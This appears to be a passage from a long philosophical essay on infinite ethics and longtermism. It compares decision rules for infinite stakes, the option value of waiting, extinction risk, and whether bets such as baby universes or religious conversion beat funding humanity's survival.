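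When such a future is possible, the convergence claim can still hold if survival increases P(+|A) − P(−|A) by more than any direct bet does. The size of the value at stake doesn't matter once it is infinite. But if survival is more likely to lead to infinite harm than to infinite good, the same rule favours extinction.

### Comparing infinite worlds place by place

A natural answer to Carlsmith's objection is to stop trying to reduce an infinite world to a single total. Tarsney and Wilkinson begin with a principle accepted in nearly every attempt to extend totalism to infinite worlds. They compare two worlds one location at a time, where a location may be a person or a position in space and time. Suppose two worlds each contain infinite value but differ at only three locations, where the first has values 0, 1, 1 and the second has 1, 0, 0. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's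 gives −1, +1 and +1 at those locations and zero everywhere else. These differences add up to 1, so the first world is better.

The same method works for gambles. For each location, we multiply each value it might have by how much the choice changes the probability of that value, then add up all the results. This kind of principle is modest because it can compare options only if the sum is the same whatever order the terms are added in. If a donor can predictably affect only finitely many locations, all the others contribute zero, so she can reason as though the locations she can affect were all that existed.

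Some infinite effects are easy to handle too. Suppose that a gift raises the chance that an infinite population comes into existence from 50% to 51%, and that everyone in it would have a life worth 1 unit. Each possible person gains 0.01 in expectation, and these gains add up to infinity, so the gift is an improvement. But suppose the lives alternate in value between +1 and −1. The total then depends on the order in which the gains and losses are added, as in the Pasadena game, so the principle doesn't determine whether the gift is an improvement.

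Layout in space and time can settle some of these cases by fixing the order in which we add up values. Bostrom discusses an immortal whose days could be worth 3, 2, 3, 2 or 4, 0, 4, 0, and so on. The first life is worse by 1 on every odd day and better by 2 on every even day. If we count the days in order, it is ahead by 1 after two days and by 500 after a thousand. If we took two odd days for every even one, its lead would keep returning to zero. Time gives us a reason to count the days in order, and a similar rule could count outwards through space.

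A drawback of rules that rely on positions in space and time is that they make the value of a world depend on where people are. Moving the same people, with the same lives, to different places might turn a better world into a worse one, which seems to conflict with impartiality. Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe a conflict between two harmless-looking principles, that a world is better if everyone in it is better off and that a world is better if every position in space and time contains more value. In an infinite world these can't both hold, so a rule that relies on positions must sometimes reject a change that makes everyone better off.

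Tarsney and Wilkinson claim that comparisons by location save much of longtermism. If our choices predictably affect only finitely many locations, which they think is nearly true of our situation, the case for longtermism is as strong as it would be in a finite universe. If our choices affect infinitely many locations and we can still compare the results, the case is stronger, because almost all the infinite effects would be in the far future. But many real choices might improve the prospects of infinitely many locations while worsening those of infinitely many others, leaving no option better than any other. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope that a correct theory will avoid this, but admit that nobody has yet found one that does. They say widespread incomparability would be a good reason to give up totalism.

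Civilization's survival is clearly one of the doubtful cases. One of their examples of a hard choice is raising the chance of a baby universe that will contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. The way lives are arranged in space might help us compare the outcomes if the good lives clearly outnumber the bad in every large region. But a baby universe becomes disconnected from its parent, and it isn't obvious how to count outwards through universes that no longer share a space. The convergence claim therefore still holds for populations whose lives are all good, but for many mixed populations it holds only if someone can defend a suitable order for counting the lives.

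Another rule that uses layout compares worlds by value density, roughly the average value per unit of space and time. This rule ranks whole worlds sensibly but makes individuals powerless, since no finite act can change the average of an infinite cosmos. Bostrom suggests counting a person's choice together with those of all her distant copies, so that saving one drowning child counts as saving infinitely many. If we also exclude larger orders of infinity, this everyday effect outweighs the speculative value of what a future civilization might build, because a person's choice is linked much more strongly to her copies' choices than to that future. The result is close to common morality but gives no special weight to survival.

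### Capping value or ignoring tiny chances

Under all these rules, infinite or unlimited stakes still determine the decision. A person might prefer to limit how much any outcome can count, or to ignore chances that are too small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that either approach has drawbacks.

In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

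She can respond in three ways. She can accept every trade, which leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, a view nearly identical to fanaticism. She can refuse one of the trades, however large the prize, which is timidity. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last isn't better than the first. This denies transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

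A cap on value makes people timid, because once a life is close to the cap, even an enormous extension adds almost nothing and so cannot justify a slightly higher risk of death. Suppose that ten billion happy years come very close to the cap, and a person must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The person might prefer the first, because the extra second of misery would outweigh all the extra happy years.

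Another odd result of capping the value of a whole world is that the value of helping people here depends on how much good exists elsewhere. If remote galaxies already contain enough flourishing to bring the world close to its cap, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty here adds almost no value. This matters to anyone who believes the cosmos is infinite, since an infinite cosmos may well contain that much flourishing. Kosonen (2022) adds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if value is additive across people, a bounded theory can recommend gambles that are better for no one and worse for some.

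A cap on value removes most of the influence that exotic hypotheses have on the convergence claim. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion lives, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of the best outcome is worth at most 10⁻⁸⁸ of a life. Survival may still be the best cause, but the reason would have to be the value of ordinary future generations. Hypotheses with substantial probabilities would keep some influence.

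An alternative to capping value is to discount small probabilities. The simplest version is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, but we may then have to ignore all of them, since a future described in enough detail is always improbable. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider tail discounting. Under this rule, we order outcomes from worst to best and set aside both ends, each containing a small fixed share of the probability. We then rank options by the expected value of the middle, using the ends only to break ties. But if one option had a chance just above the cutoff to create one life, it would be at least as good as an option with a chance just below the cutoff to create 10⁸⁰ lives, even if the two chances differed by only trillionths of a percent.

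Kosonen also points out that some people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of choices that each look acceptable but together lead to a sure loss. But she argues that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism.

Rules that ignore small chances don't necessarily exclude extinction. Earlier writers proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 144,768, but many estimates of the risk of extinction this century are far higher. Tail discounting, which ignores the unlikely outcomes at the best and worst ends of the distribution, doesn't exclude extinction either. A world full of suffering would be worse than extinction and a flourishing one would be better, and Kosonen thinks both are likely enough to leave extinction in the middle.

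Another worry is that the future is big enough to matter only if we include unlikely scenarios, such as settling other galaxies. Kosonen compares the cost-effectiveness of distributing bednets and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. If the population levels off at 11 billion and people live for 80 years on average, humanity needs to last only another 265 years for reducing the risk to save more lives in expectation.

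The hardest worry is that any one donation will almost certainly make no difference. Kosonen compares this to stopping an asteroid by launching many defences. Each has a negligible chance of working, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If everyone ignores negligible chances, nobody launches anything and the asteroid hits. She suggests people should consider what they could achieve together. A $1 billion spending programme might reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which is harder to dismiss than the effect of $2,000. But a donor controls only their own $2,000, and if they care only about its consequences, it isn't clear why the effect of everyone's money should decide what they do with theirs.

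If Kosonen is right, the advice to survive remains sound for people who discount tiny probabilities. The case for this advice rests on a large but finite future, so that case supports the same action as the convergence claim but not the claim itself. These people would ignore positronium computers at a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But a donor who thinks acausal influence across an infinite cosmos is fairly likely couldn't dismiss it for being improbable.

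Refusing to cap or discount leads back to fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas explain why fanaticism leads to what they call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a sure thing, then the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. These people could build a superb but finite utopia, but they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value. They would keep looking even as their hopes shrank, because they would never be completely certain that it was unattainable.

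For people today, however, Beckstead and Thomas think fanaticism may be less disruptive. They suggest that whatever best promotes the survival and flourishing of our descendants may be best by both finite and infinite standards, since it is unclear how else we could realistically promote an infinite payoff. This is a stabilizing assumption, and essentially the same as the convergence claim. They still dislike the reasons fanaticism gives us. For example, the main reason for you to avoid smoking might be that living longer gives someone more time to discover how to make you infinitely well off, and the risk of lung cancer might matter little by comparison.

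### Dismissing infinite stakes altogether

The problem would disappear if we could never affect anything infinite. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that our decisions can create only finite value, unless present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits how much of the universe we can reach. The physics of information limits how much any region can contain and how many degrees of better and worse a physical being can distinguish. With a firm limit on value, every option would have a finite expected value. Even Wilkinson's Aquila game would be harmless, because its problems come from outcomes of unlimited size.

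Baby universes and acausal influence are the obvious replies, because a limit calculated for the region we can reach doesn't cover the new space inside a baby universe or the distant lives that acausal influence would bring in. Manheim and Sandberg have a strong case against someone who considers only known physics and the causal effects of her acts. But they can't show that the exceptions have zero probability, and under a fanatical rule any probability above zero is enough for the exceptions to determine the choice.

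A simpler proposal is to leave infinite worlds out of the calculation however probable they are. Bostrom calls this wearing "infinity shades" and tests it with the example of a research council choosing between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group one on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one, and the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a council member who ignores infinite worlds ignores every world in which the Oxford theory is true, so she funds Cambridge. This is plainly a bad way to decide, and real councils face similar choices.

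The mistake of ignoring infinite worlds would also distort the advice to grow wiser. A civilization that made it would see no benefit in learning that endless computation was possible, because it would already have excluded every case in which the discovery led to infinite value. Ignoring infinite worlds also wouldn't restore ordinary expected value. Wilkinson notes that his argument applies just as well to theories that set infinite outcomes aside, because the expected value of the finite ones may be undefined. A threshold for ignoring low probabilities can't justify excluding infinite worlds either. Bostrom observes that we reasonably consider an infinite cosmos more likely than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, a risk nobody wants to ignore.

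Bostrom rejects the remaining way to dismiss the problem, which is to say that opposite infinite possibilities cancel, because their probabilities would have to match exactly. Suppose an act has a 0.00001 chance of leading to infinite good, and its chance of leading to infinite bad is smaller by 1 part in a trillion. Most people would call this a tie, but under the extended decision rule this difference is as decisive as one of 10 percentage points.

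Exact cancellation is believable when a person has no evidence about the direction of an effect, as with the moved chair and the Boltzmann brains, but much less so when she has even weak evidence. We have some evidence about survival, since an extinct species can't build endless computers or create universes. Cancellation for every act would also undermine the convergence claim, because infinite possibilities would then cancel for survival too, and exotic hypotheses would give us no reason to prefer any act over another.

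### Living with doubt about the rule

Most people who study these rules will end up unsure which is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that following a timid rule and giving fanaticism only a small probability may not prevent fanatical choices. Suppose the donor applies expected utility theory to her uncertainty about theories of value, and prefers any option that is better according to some of her theories and worse according to none. Her overall scale of value must then be a weighted sum of the scales that the theories use. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so her choices will be fanatical even if that theory has a weight of only 1% and she is 99% sure that fanaticism is false.

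She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most probable, as some philosophers recommend. But she then gives up hedging, and a small change in her confidence could reverse her priorities. In the table, "survives" means that under that rule, exotic hypotheses still support survival, open options and wisdom, on the conditions stated.

| Rule | How it ranks options | Main cost | Does the convergence claim survive? |
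|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | By probability-weighted total value | Every option is infinite or undefined | No, because no option is better than any other |
| Invariant value theory | By expected value after trimming equal slices from both ends, as the slices shrink | Violates independence, and small changes to the far future outweigh any finite benefit now | Yes for vast finite stakes, if survival improves the future on balance |
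| Extended decision rule | By chance of infinite good minus chance of infinite bad, with finite value breaking ties | Fanatical, and ignores mixed infinite worlds | Yes, if survival raises the difference more than any direct bet |
| Comparison by location | By adding up differences at each person or place | Gives no verdict on many mixed populations | Partly, where the differences have a definite sum |
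| Layout in space and time | By comparing growing regions, or average value per region | Makes value depend on where people are | Partly, if the lives have a defensible order |
| Capped value | By expected value, with a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be | Timid, and can depend on distant galaxies | Only weakly, since improbable hypotheses hardly count |
| Tail discounting | By expected value without the extreme ends, except in ties | Arbitrary threshold with drastic effects near it | Mostly not, though ordinary reasons for survival remain |
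| Ignoring infinite worlds | By expected value in finite worlds only | Distorts choices such as the research council's | No for infinite stakes, because the rule excludes them |

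## Checking whether the payoff can wait

The convergence claim advises people to leave direct bets to a mature civilization. That is sensible only if the payoff will still be available and someone is left to collect it. Economists have studied a similar problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible choices. For example, a government that puts off building a dam can still build it next year, but it can't get the valley back once the dam has flooded it. The three economists showed that a planner who compares only the expected benefits of building and not building will build too readily, even if she isn't averse to risk, because she ignores what she might learn by waiting.

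### The value of learning first

Suppose an irreversible act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting now is worth 1 on average (half of 10, minus half of 8), so it is better than never acting. But if someone could first find out which outcome to expect, they would act only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 5 on average. The difference of 4 is the option value of waiting.

Only a civilization that still exists when the answer arrives can get the 5. If its chance of surviving until then is *s*, waiting is worth 5*s*, which is more than 1 when *s* exceeds 0.2. So even a civilization with a 75% chance of dying out first should wait, as long as the answer is certain to come and the act is still possible when it does.

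Neither condition is guaranteed. A civilization that survives without learning anything can only take the same gamble later, which is worth 1. One that learns the answer after the opportunity has gone gets nothing. Write *o* for the chance that the option stays open and *l* for the chance of learning the answer. Waiting is then worth

*s* × *o* × (1 + 4*l*)

If all three chances are one half, waiting is worth 0.75, and it is better to act now. Raising the chance of survival to 0.9 raises the value of waiting to 1.35, which makes waiting the better choice. Because the chances are multiplied together, improving any one of them makes the others more valuable. For example, wisdom is useless if civilization goes extinct, and survival is worth much less if no options remain. This interaction is the best reason for the convergence claim's joint recommendation of survival, open options and wisdom.

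The case for waiting weakens as people become more confident that the outcome will be good. If the good outcome has a 95% chance, acting now is worth 9.1 and learning first is worth 9.5, so waiting is better only if the chance of surviving to learn is above about 96%. The case disappears if the act is easy to reverse, since people could act now and undo a bad result. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, and then a small, reversible trial is better than waiting or going ahead in full. Most exotic hypotheses leave us deeply uncertain, which favors waiting, but they differ widely in how reversible a direct bet would be.

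### Comparing a direct bet with spending on survival

Money that someone doesn't put into a direct bet can help humanity survive, so a funder has to compare the two. Three quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the direct bet succeeds, if the hypothesis is true.
- *d* is the rise in the chance of reaching maturity that the same money would buy.
- *r* is the chance that a mature civilization collects the payoff, if the hypothesis is true.

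Let *h* be the funder's credence in the hypothesis, meaning how probable she thinks it is, and *V* the size of the payoff. The direct bet is worth *h* × *q* × *V*, and spending on survival is worth *h* × *d* × *r* × *V*. Since *h* and *V* appear in both, they cancel, and the bet wins only if

*q* > *d* × *r*

Suppose that *d* is one in a million. At Kosonen's illustrative rate of $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in extinction risk, this would cost $100 million, if every civilization that avoids extinction reaches maturity. Suppose also that *r* is 0.1, so that nine in ten mature civilizations fail to collect the payoff or decide against it. The bet must then have a better than 1 in 10 million chance of success.

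As with Bostrom's decent and violent societies, the probability of the hypothesis therefore makes no difference to the choice. A bigger prize raises the value of survival and of a direct bet by the same factor, though people who promote direct bets tend to stress the prize's size. An infinite prize changes little, because the extended decision rule compares the probabilities *h* × *q* and *h* × *d* × *r* directly and gives the same answer, provided that neither option affects the chance of infinite harm.

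A bet on one hypothesis must be more effective to match survival when survival serves several hypotheses. Suppose there are three, with credences of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and that *d* and *r* are as before. If the payoffs are equal, the value of survival is proportional to the sum of the credences, 0.0111, while the value of a bet on the third hypothesis is proportional only to 0.0001. That bet must be 111 times as effective as it would need to be if the third hypothesis were the only one.

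| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of success a bet must exceed, if all payoffs are equal | The same, if C is worth a million times as much as A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| B | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

In the last column, the stakes under C are so large that A and B add almost nothing to the value of survival. The bar for a bet on C falls back to about 10⁻⁷, the same as if C were the only hypothesis. So the premise that survival serves many hypotheses at once helps only when their stakes are similar.

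Under the extended decision rule all infinite payoffs count alike, so the column for equal payoffs applies. But Bostrom mentions that the rule could have extra stages in which larger infinities always take priority over smaller ones. (Some infinities are larger than others; for example, there are more points on a line than there are whole numbers.) Then if one hypothesis involved a larger infinite payoff than all the others, the choice would depend on that hypothesis alone, however improbable it was. Survival could still be the better choice, but only if it gave a better chance of that payoff.

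### Positronium research and baby universes

Dyson's Wager compares positronium research with bednets, but funding survival is a much stronger alternative. At Kosonen's rate, $2,000 raises the chance of survival by 2 in 10¹¹. If *r* is 0.1 and endless positronium computing is possible, that raises the chance of the payoff by 2 in 10¹². Suppose that giving the same $2,000 to the researchers has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance overall of bringing about the infinite payoff. Then the survival fund is better unless the donor's credence in endless positronium computing is below about 5 in 10⁸⁹, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a credence that low.

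The 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is only a stipulation, but we can estimate the chance from what must happen for the research to matter. Positronium will be plentiful only in the far future, so someone has to survive to build the computers. Those people must also need an idea from today's research that they would never have found for themselves. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching maturity, and $100 million of research has a 1 in 100 chance of producing an essential idea. The research then clears the bar of 10⁻⁷ only if there is at least a 1 in 50,000 chance that every later physicist would have missed the idea. But a mature civilization by definition knows enough to judge such projects and carry them out. It could hardly have missed the idea, so funding the research looks like a much worse bet than working on survival.

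The physics is also discouraging. Even after galaxies have become isolated, anything that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light years from its home group can never return. Ord notes that some schemes for endless computation, including Dyson's, need structures that grow without limit, which this boundary seems to rule out. That would lower *h*, which makes the bet harder to justify when survival also matters under other hypotheses, but would not affect the comparison if positronium were the only hypothesis.

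Baby universes are harder to dismiss, because a universe that physicists created next year would continue even if humanity died out the year after. The chance of success therefore need only exceed 10⁻⁷ for each $100 million. Physicists have neither a suitable seed nor the energies required, so the chance may still be too low. But a breakthrough could remove these obstacles, and a direct bet might then pass the test.

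The test so far assumes that a new universe is equally good whoever makes it, so passing it wouldn't settle the matter. Its creators couldn't inspect, improve or close down the new universe once the wormhole had pinched shut, so the arithmetic of irreversible acts applies. Suppose that a new universe is worth +10 or −8, with equal chance, and that a mature civilization would know which. A universe made today is then worth 1 on average, while the option to make one later is worth 5, because the civilization would use it only if the universe would be good. The required chance of success therefore rises fivefold, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the bad outcome were −10 instead, a universe made today would be worth nothing on average, and no chance of success would be high enough.

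### What the universe takes away in the meantime

The most obvious drawback of waiting is that the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, where light from galaxies reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond that limit.

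About three more galaxies move beyond our reach every year. Ord calls losses like this "beyond normal comprehension", since they amount to thousands of stars every second, but he thinks the proportion is usually what matters. Each year of delay shrinks the region we can affect by only one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and 100 million years about 2%. The loss becomes serious at a billion years, when it reaches a fifth of the galaxies, and by 10 billion years it reaches four fifths.

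So a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what a civilization does in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. A long wait would also be worthwhile if it led to faster ships, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of their speed. Ships that travel at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can. If a million years of engineering made them just 1% faster, they could reach about 3% more matter, while the delay would lose 0.02%.

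These figures apply if value is proportional to the number of galaxies, as with filling them all with happy lives, but they may not apply to exotic projects. Carlsmith observes in *On infinite ethics* that, on a view that adds up value, a one in a billion chance of controlling a billion galaxies is as good as one galaxy for certain. Beckstead suggests that infinite projects may not scale with resources, in which case the two would no longer be equally good. A project that needed at least 10 billion galaxies would lose nothing until fewer than that remained, and then it would become impossible. A delay of a few thousand years would matter only if the number of galaxies were just above what the project needed.

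Waiting might even increase the payoff. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced aliens may be hard to find because they are aestivating, which means lying dormant through a hot season. Their reasoning starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. Some kinds of computing don't erase anything, but any computer that runs for long enough must erase bits to correct errors. Halving the temperature doubles the number of erasures that each unit of energy will pay for. Deep space is now at about 3 kelvin and will cool to some 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so the same energy would eventually buy up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. If so, the Earth's mass, converted to energy and used at the end, would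 support more computing than the whole observable universe could if someone burned it now.

If waiting another year always brought a gain, a civilization would never have a right year to begin. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years. It may make sense to begin earlier, after some 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The gain from waiting is enormous but finite, so it gives no new support to the hypothesis of endless computation.

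Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that even the finite gain rests on a mistake. Erasing a bit produces entropy, or disorder, which has to go somewhere. Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assume that it must go into the background radiation of space, where dumping it takes less energy as the radiation cools. But the universe today is full of things at different temperatures, such as stars and cold gas. An ideal engine running between a hot body and a cold one can pump the disorder into the cold one, and the number of bits it can erase this way doesn't depend on the temperature of space. Until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all such temperature differences, it therefore gains nothing by waiting.

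Their reply seems right about the present universe, although they warn that their model leaves out features of the expansion that could undermine both arguments. If they are right, there is no reward for postponing computation and a mild reason to hurry, because a star shining into empty space wastes a temperature difference that someone could have used. But stars burn for billions of years, so this is no reason to hurry within the next few centuries. And only a civilization that already controls whole galaxies would face the choice of whether to aestivate, so we would have to reach that stage first.

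### The danger of not surviving the wait

For us, the risk of dying out is a much stronger reason against delay than the loss of galaxies. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines the view that the risk of existential catastrophe is about 20% this century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is about 0.22% a year, roughly 11 million times the yearly loss of galaxies. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. In the invented case of the irreversible act, waiting was better if the chance of surviving to learn the answer exceeded 20%. At this level of risk, that chance is 21% after seven centuries and 17% after eight, so waiting is better only if the answer comes within about seven hundred years.

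Aestivation would require far greater safety. Even if it multiplied the payoff by 10³⁰, the chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years would have to be at least 1 in 10³⁰ for the wait to be worthwhile, which allows a risk of no more than about 1 in 200 million per century. Sandberg and colleagues assume that mature civilizations have reduced their risks to a minimum, and they accept that giving future goods much less weight is rational in a dangerous environment.

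Continuing risk also lowers the value of surviving this century. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, the risk never changes, and every catastrophe causes extinction. The whole future is then worth only 4*v* in expectation if the risk is 20% a century, compared with nearly 1,000*v* if it is 0.1%.

In this model, a higher risk does not make reducing it more urgent, because halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% in every century, getting through this one secures 5*v*, made up of this century's value, *v*, and the 4*v* humanity can expect from later ones. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting that 5*v*, which is worth half of *v*. If the risk is 2% in every century, getting through this one secures 50*v*, but halving this century's risk adds just one percentage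 point, which is again worth half of *v*. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth no more than *v*.

More optimistic assumptions raise the figure, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, the tenth century, counting this one as the first, is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, but about 5 million times *v* if it is 0.02%. Lasting reductions in risk don't raise the figure much for pessimists either. With constant value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of *v*.

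These limits apply to value that arrives century by century, and Thorstad largely sets infinite value aside. A single infinite payoff at maturity would escape the limits, but humanity would still have to survive until then. Suppose maturity is ten centuries away, the risk is 20% in each, and $100 million reduces this century's risk by one in a million. If the money saves humanity this century, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving the next nine. So *d* is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the bar for a direct bet falls from 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. If maturity is a hundred centuries away, the bar falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

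This doesn't help all direct bets equally. Positronium research is useful only if someone survives to build the computers, so a long run of dangerous centuries reduces its chances too. A baby universe made today could succeed even if no one here survived. So someone who is deeply pessimistic about the next ten thousand years and fairly hopeful about what a new universe would contain has a real argument for trying to make one as soon as possible.

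Endless computation faces an even worse problem, because at any constant risk, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. The risk has to keep falling fast enough to keep that chance above zero. Sandberg and colleagues mention that, in principle, a civilization could achieve this by continually adding backup copies of whatever must last. The number of copies can grow very slowly but must grow without limit, so a civilization with a finite amount of matter would eventually run out of material for them.

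A defender of the convergence claim would naturally reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the danger lasts for only two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, *d* falls by only a fifth, and the bar for a direct bet is 8 × 10⁻⁸. Ord gives one reason to expect risk to fall: a civilization spread over many stars could survive the loss of any one settlement. This is persuasive for asteroids and local plagues, but less so for wars or destructive ideologies, which Ord expects could still spread between settlements while they remained in contact. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. The convergence claim requires a fair chance, though not certainty, that the danger will end.

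### Studying infinite prospects early

A funder who is reluctant to bet on any one hypothesis but uneasy about ignoring them all could pay people to study them. Under Bostrom's extended decision rule, such study might even be a top priority.

The value of an early answer depends on what would happen without it. In the invented case, learning first was worth 4 more than acting blindly, but a study adds that full amount only if nobody would otherwise learn the answer in time. Suppose the answer will arrive anyway in a hundred years, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then. Having the answer today is worth 5 and waiting is worth 80% of that, or 4, so a study that gave the answer today would add 1. With a 99% chance of survival, it would add only 0.05. If nobody can carry out the act until the far future, as with positronium computers, knowing the answer today gains nothing by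 itself.

Early study might still help by making a mature civilization more likely to collect the payoff. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching maturity, and take the earlier figures of one in a million for *d* and 0.1 for *r*. Spending $100 million on research is then better than spending it on survival if the research raises *r* by more than 1 in 5 million. Even that small an increase may be hard to achieve, because the improvement has to last and our successors will probably redo most of the work with better tools.

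Carlsmith is similarly unsure, writing that it "may well make sense" to start on a full understanding of infinite ethics now, "or it might not". If the eventual theory needs concepts beyond present-day minds, papers written this decade could be about as useful to the people who develop it as medieval alchemy is to a chemist. The papers might still be of some use now, since he also values the subject as a lesson in how strange the priorities of a wise future could be.

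David Manheim and Sandberg had argued that our decisions can create only finite value. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Manheim objected that the topic already takes up too much effort and has little bearing on real decisions. Carlsmith pointed to possible errors in physics and to acausal influence. Manheim answered that people with limited time can't examine every possibility that has some chance of mattering, and that ideas that attract attention because they are interesting should meet a higher standard of plausibility. He added that most changes in physics have tightened the limits on what is possible.

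Manheim's objection is a good reason to keep the field small, but it doesn't show that nobody should work in it. Our successors can study the mathematics of infinite worlds as well as we can, and probably better. But if an opportunity closes before maturity, only people alive before it closes can discover the deadline in time. A small research budget should therefore go first to looking for such deadlines.

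## Hypotheses that call for action now

Waiting for wiser successors is a poor plan if the payoff will be gone when they arrive, or if people are affecting it already. A funder can look for such cases by asking three questions about each exotic hypothesis:

1. Does the opportunity expire before a mature civilization could take it?
2. Can people today already affect the payoff?
3. Does acting on the hypothesis take money or effort away from survival?

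If nobody alive can affect the outcome, there is nothing to do yet. If people can affect it but the opportunity will last, they can usually do better by learning more first. Acting now makes the most sense when the opportunity is closing and people can already affect the outcome. It is easiest to justify when it does not reduce civilization's chance of survival.

The hypotheses about endless computation and baby universes don't meet these conditions, since nobody can run endless computations or create baby universes today, and neither opportunity seems likely to close soon unless humanity dies out. The hypotheses about religion, simulation and acausal influence are more urgent.

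### Afterlives with a deadline

Many religious people believe that a person's fate after death depends on what they believed or how they lived. If they are right, any effort to improve a person's fate by changing their beliefs or conduct must succeed before that person dies.

This gives a simple argument for funding conversion. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a certain religion is true and offers eternal happiness only to its followers. If her $2,000 produces one lasting convert, that person gains a one in a thousand chance of an infinite good. Giving a child who would have died of malaria a few more decades of life looks trivial by comparison.

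The test for direct bets doesn't protect survival spending here. A bet has to beat the chance that the same money would help a mature civilization collect the payoff, but a mature civilization can collect nothing for people who died without converting. For those people, the bar is zero. (Some religions set a later deadline. Latter-day Saints baptize living people on behalf of the dead, so on their view a later civilization could still help someone who dies today.)

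The strength of the argument depends on the decision rule. Under the extended decision rule, one more convert probably makes no difference. If the religion is true, many of its followers are presumably in heaven already, so the world contains infinite good whether or not the donor gives. Comparing worlds by location gives the donor a stronger case if each day of each person's existence is a location, because the convert's days after death improve and nobody else's get worse. If each whole person is a location, the convert's gain is an infinite value at a single location, and *On infinite ethics* notes that very few theories can handle that.

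The most familiar objection is that a rival religion might be true instead. Suppose the donor gives religion A a 2% chance of being true and religion B a 1% chance, and each admits only its own followers to heaven. Converting an unbeliever to A raises that person's chance of heaven from zero to 2%. Converting a follower of B raises it only from 1% to 2%. The gain is equally small for an unbeliever if B forgives honest doubt but not the worship of a false god. Rivalry therefore reduces the benefit without necessarily cancelling it. But if the donor has the two probabilities reversed, her gift halves the chance of heaven for every follower of B it converts.

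Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, mentions another reply to Pascal, William James's objection that God may not reward people who believe because of a calculation. This is a serious problem for someone who converts for the sake of expected value, but less so for someone who funds missionaries, because the donor does the calculating and the converts may believe sincerely.

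A later civilization might find out which religion, if any, is true, and everyone born afterwards would benefit. That is a good reason to want humanity to survive, but it doesn't help people who die before the discovery. Even a very advanced civilization might have no way to observe an afterlife, and if it could never learn the answer, waiting would gain nothing.

Carlsmith distrusts the reasoning itself. He thinks it is fine to let strange ideas into one's worldview "in grounded and suitably humble ways", but bad to do "brittle and stupid stuff" for their sake. He is more skeptical of the various religions than of baby universes. His distrust is a good reason not to abandon a career or sell a house for such ideas. It doesn't apply to a believer who has other grounds for her faith, and it is a weaker objection to a small gift. But it still matters to a donor who is mostly guessing at the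 probabilities of rival religions, because she can't be confident that her gift does more good than harm.

### Where to give if only infinite value counts

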